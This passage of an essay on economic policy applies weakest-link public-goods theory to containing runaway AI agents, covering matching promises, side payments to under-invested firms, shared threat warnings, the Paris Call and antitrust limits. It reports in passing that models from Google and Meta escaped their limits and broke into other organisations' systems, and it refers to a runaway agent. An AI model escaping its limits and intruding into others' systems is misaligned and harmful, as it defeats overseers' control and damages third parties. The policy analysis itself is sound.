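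Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did. Neither result shows that criminals laundered less money, because a country can pass a law and barely enforce it. The lost capital also hurts businesses that had no part in the failure.

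Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years. Exclusion has little further effect on a country that already has few dealings with foreign banks, and it might have as little effect on a hosting company that serves mainly criminals. Such companies remain outside the standard, and other companies can only refuse their traffic and payments.

### Promising to match the least careful

A company that fears doing more than the others could make its effort conditional on theirs. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies promises of this kind. Each player deposits money and submits a rule that sets its contribution based on what the others contribute. A smart contract, a blockchain program that nobody can alter afterwards, finds contributions that fit all the rules, collects them and returns the rest of each deposit.

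Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that a player in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution among the others. A player who does this never puts in effort that someone else's carelessness wastes. If everyone adopts the rule, full effort by all is an equilibrium, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard argue that a large group of strangers could in principle reach it on the first attempt.

This is a theoretical result, and it depends on a generous assumption. If everybody promises to match the lowest level, every common level is consistent with the promises, including zero. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of promises by whichever of these outcomes they like best. In practice, the program would need an instruction to choose the highest level.

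In the four-firm example, matching would solve only the problem of expectations. The bank wants no more than 1.39 units of effort, so it would promise to match the others only up to that level. The firms would then reach their best equilibrium but not the optimum. A program also can't measure how carefully a bank questions a new customer. Matching promises therefore work better for a shared fund than for each company's own precautions.

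A fund for finding flaws in shared software would follow the summation rule, for which Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each company promise to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Suppose four companies can each give up to $6 million, in whole millions, and one gives only $5 million. For each of the other three, the average is then $5.67 million, so they also give $5 million, and the company that gave less can't benefit from larger contributions by the others. If they rounded up, they would still give $6 million, and that company would gain by giving less.

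### Paying the firms with too little at stake

In the four-firm example, moving from the best equilibrium to the optimal standard of 2.20 units per firm would cost the bank and the identity provider $0.26 million each, so they will accept the standard only if they are paid to join or penalized for refusing. The lab would gain $1.97 million, so it could pay both firms their $0.26 million and still be $1.46 million ahead.

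Simon Vicary showed in 1990 that a richer member of a weakest-link group can gain by giving income to a poorer member whose low contribution limits the group. This works if the poorer member spends some of the gift on the public good. In the four-firm example, wealth doesn't affect how much protection the bank wants, so the lab would have to make its payment conditional on the bank's effort.

The payment also has to allow for imperfect inspections. Suppose an auditor has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the bank has fallen short, and the lab pays the bank nothing if the auditor notices. The bank would then comply only if offered at least $0.51 million, because it could be paid without doing the work. Paying that much to both firms would still leave the lab $0.95 million better off. If auditors catch fewer than about 26 per cent of shortfalls, the arrangement is no longer worthwhile for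 the lab, even before counting the cost of the audits.

If the firms divided the whole cost in proportion to their stakes, which might seem fairer, all four would want exactly 2.20 units. But the lab would pay $4.9 million of the $8.8 million total and end up $0.7 million worse off than without an agreement. It would have no reason to sign unless it expected the firms to settle in a much worse equilibrium without one.

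A strong company may also be able to protect itself without bringing the others up to its level. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks makes this objection to Hirshleifer's best-known example, an island that floods if any resident's sea wall is too low. A nervous resident could build a wall around their own land, including the side that faces their neighbour.

On Brooks's square island, two residents who act separately build five lengths of wall, while a shared wall around the coast needs only four. Similarly, a cloud provider that distrusts identity providers can recheck every customer itself. A common standard would reduce the need for this second check, and the saving could help pay for the standard. But Brooks also shows that if one resident hardly values protection, the shared wall can be worse than letting the other build alone. A uniform standard could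 be similarly wasteful for small companies that would be of no use to a runaway agent.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, look for institutions that can help without forcing anyone. In one of their examples, two countries each choose whether to act. If only one acts, it gains 1 and the other gains 3. If both act, each gains 2, and if neither acts, neither gains anything. If each country decides by tossing its own coin, each gains 1.5 on average, because a quarter of the time neither acts. If an institution instead tosses one coin to decide which country acts, each gains 2 on average, and neither has a reason to disobey. Two labs could apply the same principle by taking turns running a shared warning service.

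They also warn that treaties often just record what the signatories would have done anyway. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels, but on average they had already made two-thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty.

### Sharing warnings and checking claims

A company that warns others about a runaway agent gains little and may attract lawsuits or bad publicity. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models how much shared information can matter. A defender has to protect N systems, and its capacity to analyse threats is spread thinly across all of them. Before either side invests in AI, the attacker's return on further effort, relative to the defender's, is

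α · N / (δ₀ · s · [1 + γ(N − 1)])

Here α is the power of AI for attack, δ₀ · s is its power for defence, and γ measures how much a signal from one system helps to protect the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A ratio below 1 favours the defender. Suppose there are ten systems and AI is twice as useful for defence as for attack. The ratio is 5 if the defender shares nothing between systems, 0.91 if γ is one half, and 0.5 if sharing is complete, in which case the number of systems does not affect the ratio.

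Bono derives this for one organisation that protects several of its own systems. By analogy, separate companies would overspend on defences that divert attackers to others and underspend on shared detection. This fits the record of the takedown firms, which harmed their clients by not sharing their lists of phishing sites with one another.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. They included three of the largest cloud providers, but no bank and none of the Chinese labs that publish leading open-weight models. Membership also did not ensure prompt warnings, since Google did not confirm its May 2026 incidents until September.

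A useful warning would include details that other companies can check against their own records, such as server names, account names and stolen credentials. Companies should send it before they know who is responsible, because the recipient may be able to tell them. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence in July and took days to connect it. A neutral body could remove the sender's name, which would make companies less reluctant to report their own failures.

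Warnings work only if the recipients act on them, so they don't replace a minimum standard. Inspectors need to test what a company does, because the certificate authority DigiNotar passed its audits while missing 30 critical updates. They could try to open a bank account or rent a server in the name of an invented business, as researchers once bought goods from spammers to find the spammers' banks. Publishing the failure rate would give companies a definite number to match.

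### The Paris Call and competition law

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security includes two of these measures. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies signed the Call on November 9, 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

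In the experiments, players who coordinated through messages named the exact number they meant to choose. But signatories of the Paris Call can't tell how much testing the others have promised, so the Call gives them little added reason to expect a high level. The promise of alerts is more useful, because a single good warning can help everyone. Otherwise, the Call may only record what its signatories already intended to do, as the Helsinki Protocol did.

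The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Models from Google and Meta had escaped their limits and broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the year. The Call could still grow as Weber's groups did if the signatories published what they had done and required later members to meet the same standard.

Labs that try to reach a more definite agreement may face challenges under competition law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

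Some of the remedies carry more legal risk than others. An agreement among competitors to release fewer or weaker products is close to what competition law exists to prevent. Sharing technical warnings is much safer. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A lab that pays a bank to improve its checks is not dealing with a competitor, so the rules on agreements between competitors would not apply.

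Exclusion was the most effective remedy in laboratory experiments, but it is legally harder because a joint refusal to deal with a rival can be an illegal boycott. Companies can reduce the legal risk by each deciding separately, on published criteria, as browser makers do. Matching promises about the pace of development are even riskier, because each company would openly make its own restraint depend on its rivals'. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting the standard itself and deciding who has failed it.

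A general antitrust exemption for safety agreements would protect useful cooperation, but labs could also use it to keep out smaller rivals by setting standards those rivals can't afford. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one and welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which information labs may share and what kind of common standard they may adopt. Their guidance would not bind a lab in another country or a person running an open-weight model at home.
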